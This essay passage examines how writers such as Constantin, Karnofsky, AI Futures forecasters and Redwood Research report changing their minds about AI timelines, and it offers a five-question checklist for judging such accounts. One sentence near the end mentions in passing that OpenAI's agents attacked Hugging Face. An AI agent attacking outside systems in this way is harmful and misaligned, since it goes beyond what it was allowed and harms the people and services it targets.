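In *Rethinking AI*, Sarah Constantin withdraws her April 2023 post on why she wasn't an AI doomer. She had mostly argued that machine learning wasn't on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special. She now thinks the industry will create real minds sooner or later.

She uses separate headings for what she still doubts, what she has changed her mind about and what she doesn't know, so readers can see that she hasn't come to expect catastrophe. She still thinks AI can't master the physical world without experiments, and makes the testable prediction that no drug will enter clinical trials without some laboratory test before the animal tests. She doesn't know what would happen after AGI because she hasn't thought about it enough.

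Her reason for changing her mind is also clear enough to criticise. She had assumed that nobody would pay for expensive, unfashionable approaches such as AI-trained robots, but then investors put $675 million into one robotics company, Figure AI. The investment shows that companies will try hard to make such approaches work, but it is weaker evidence that they will succeed.

Holden Karnofsky (2016) wrote *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* while leading Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. He had a practical reason to explain himself, because his change of mind helped lead the organization to fund work on AI risk. The longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his initial position on each issue, what changed, and what he did as a result.

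He had found the case for AI risk interesting but noticed that hardly any relevant experts endorsed it. He guessed that they had a good counterargument, perhaps that advanced AI would be a tool people consult rather than an agent with its own goals. In 2012 he published a long critique along these lines. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and found that many of their colleagues were uninterested but had no concrete reasons.

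The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influenced Karnofsky most. He says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, the leading researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky saw no critic in the field use the tool argument. He also quotes a guess he published in June 2014 that the field's inaction might be unjustified, which shows that he was already changing his mind.

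He may have counted the same evidence twice, a weakness he partly points out himself. As he came to trust the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, he took its arguments about AI more seriously. Its early interest in AI risk in turn improved his opinion of the community. He gives no probabilities, but he says his new views may be as flawed as his old ones, or more so.

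The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasters' median dates for milestones such as a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, as moving his median from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seems to be coming in 2027 "after all", which suggests he had come to expect it later.

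The post also reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to benchmarks accelerating as much as they did. Conversion stories nearly always leave out such estimates, which help readers judge how large a change of mind is reasonable. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 7% chance to the theory that AI is about to speed up its own development. The acceleration is 30% likely if the theory is true and 2% likely if it isn't, which makes it about 4% likely overall. Seeing the acceleration should raise the forecaster's confidence in the theory from 7% to 53%. Mowshowitz still worries that some people have gone too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

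In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the writer reports raising their estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. The writer is thus treating the new evidence as a little more than doubling the odds, but adds that these guesses are rather unstable.

People can also record their views before changing them. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It then lists what could bring those dates forward, such as AI speeding up AI research, and what could push them back, such as a shortage of computing power. If the writer announces a change of mind in 2028, readers will be able to compare the new view with this record.

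### Five questions to ask

These examples suggest a short checklist for anyone reading, or writing, an account of a change of mind:

1. Is there a dated statement of the earlier view? Constantin names the post she is withdrawing.
2. How probable did the writer think the claim was before and after, and by what date? Redwood's writer gives both figures.
3. What evidence moved the writer, and how likely did it seem beforehand? Kokotajlo had put a number on it.
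4. What does the writer still believe? Constantin gives this its own heading.
5. What would change the writer's mind back? In June 2025 Patel named the problem whose solution would make AI far more valuable.

The techno-optimist essay does reasonably well on the fourth question, because the writer still dislikes AI slop and distrusts many of the industry's leaders. The writer explains what changed their mind but not how surprising it was, and gives no dates, probabilities or conditions for changing back.

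A writer can answer all five questions and still be wrong. Lifland's two medians are about three years apart, so at least one will turn out to be off by more than a year. But readers will be able to see by how much, which they can't do with a statement like "I used to scoff".

### What careful accounts cost

Dated forecasts are easier to hold against the people who make them than vague ones. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, points out that the head of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, then a few months later said 2030, give or take a year. The first forecast implies 2031 to 2036 and the second 2029 to 2031, so they overlap only in 2031. In March 2025, Roose had quoted him as saying three to five years, which implied 2028 to 2030. Hassabis may have had good reasons for moving back and forth, but one commenter under Marcus's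 post called people like him charlatans.

Careful accounts can also go out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* examines seven pieces of evidence and ends with his updated timelines, but Wiblin recorded it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Accounts of these changes may also interest fewer readers. Most people would probably rather read about someone crying at GPT-4 than about a median forecast moving by three years. Mowshowitz recommends the full AI Futures post "if and only if you care a lot about such details" and summarises it for everyone else.

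Patel's essay suggests that the loss needn't be large. It had wide probability distributions and two separate bets, yet it had 1,454 likes on a copy of his podcast's home page, more than any other post listed there. But it also had a clear headline and the saxophone, and his subscribers were already interested in AI, so a newspaper columnist might not do as well. Karnofsky's solution was to publish a short post for most people and link to the long document for anyone who wanted to check his reasons.
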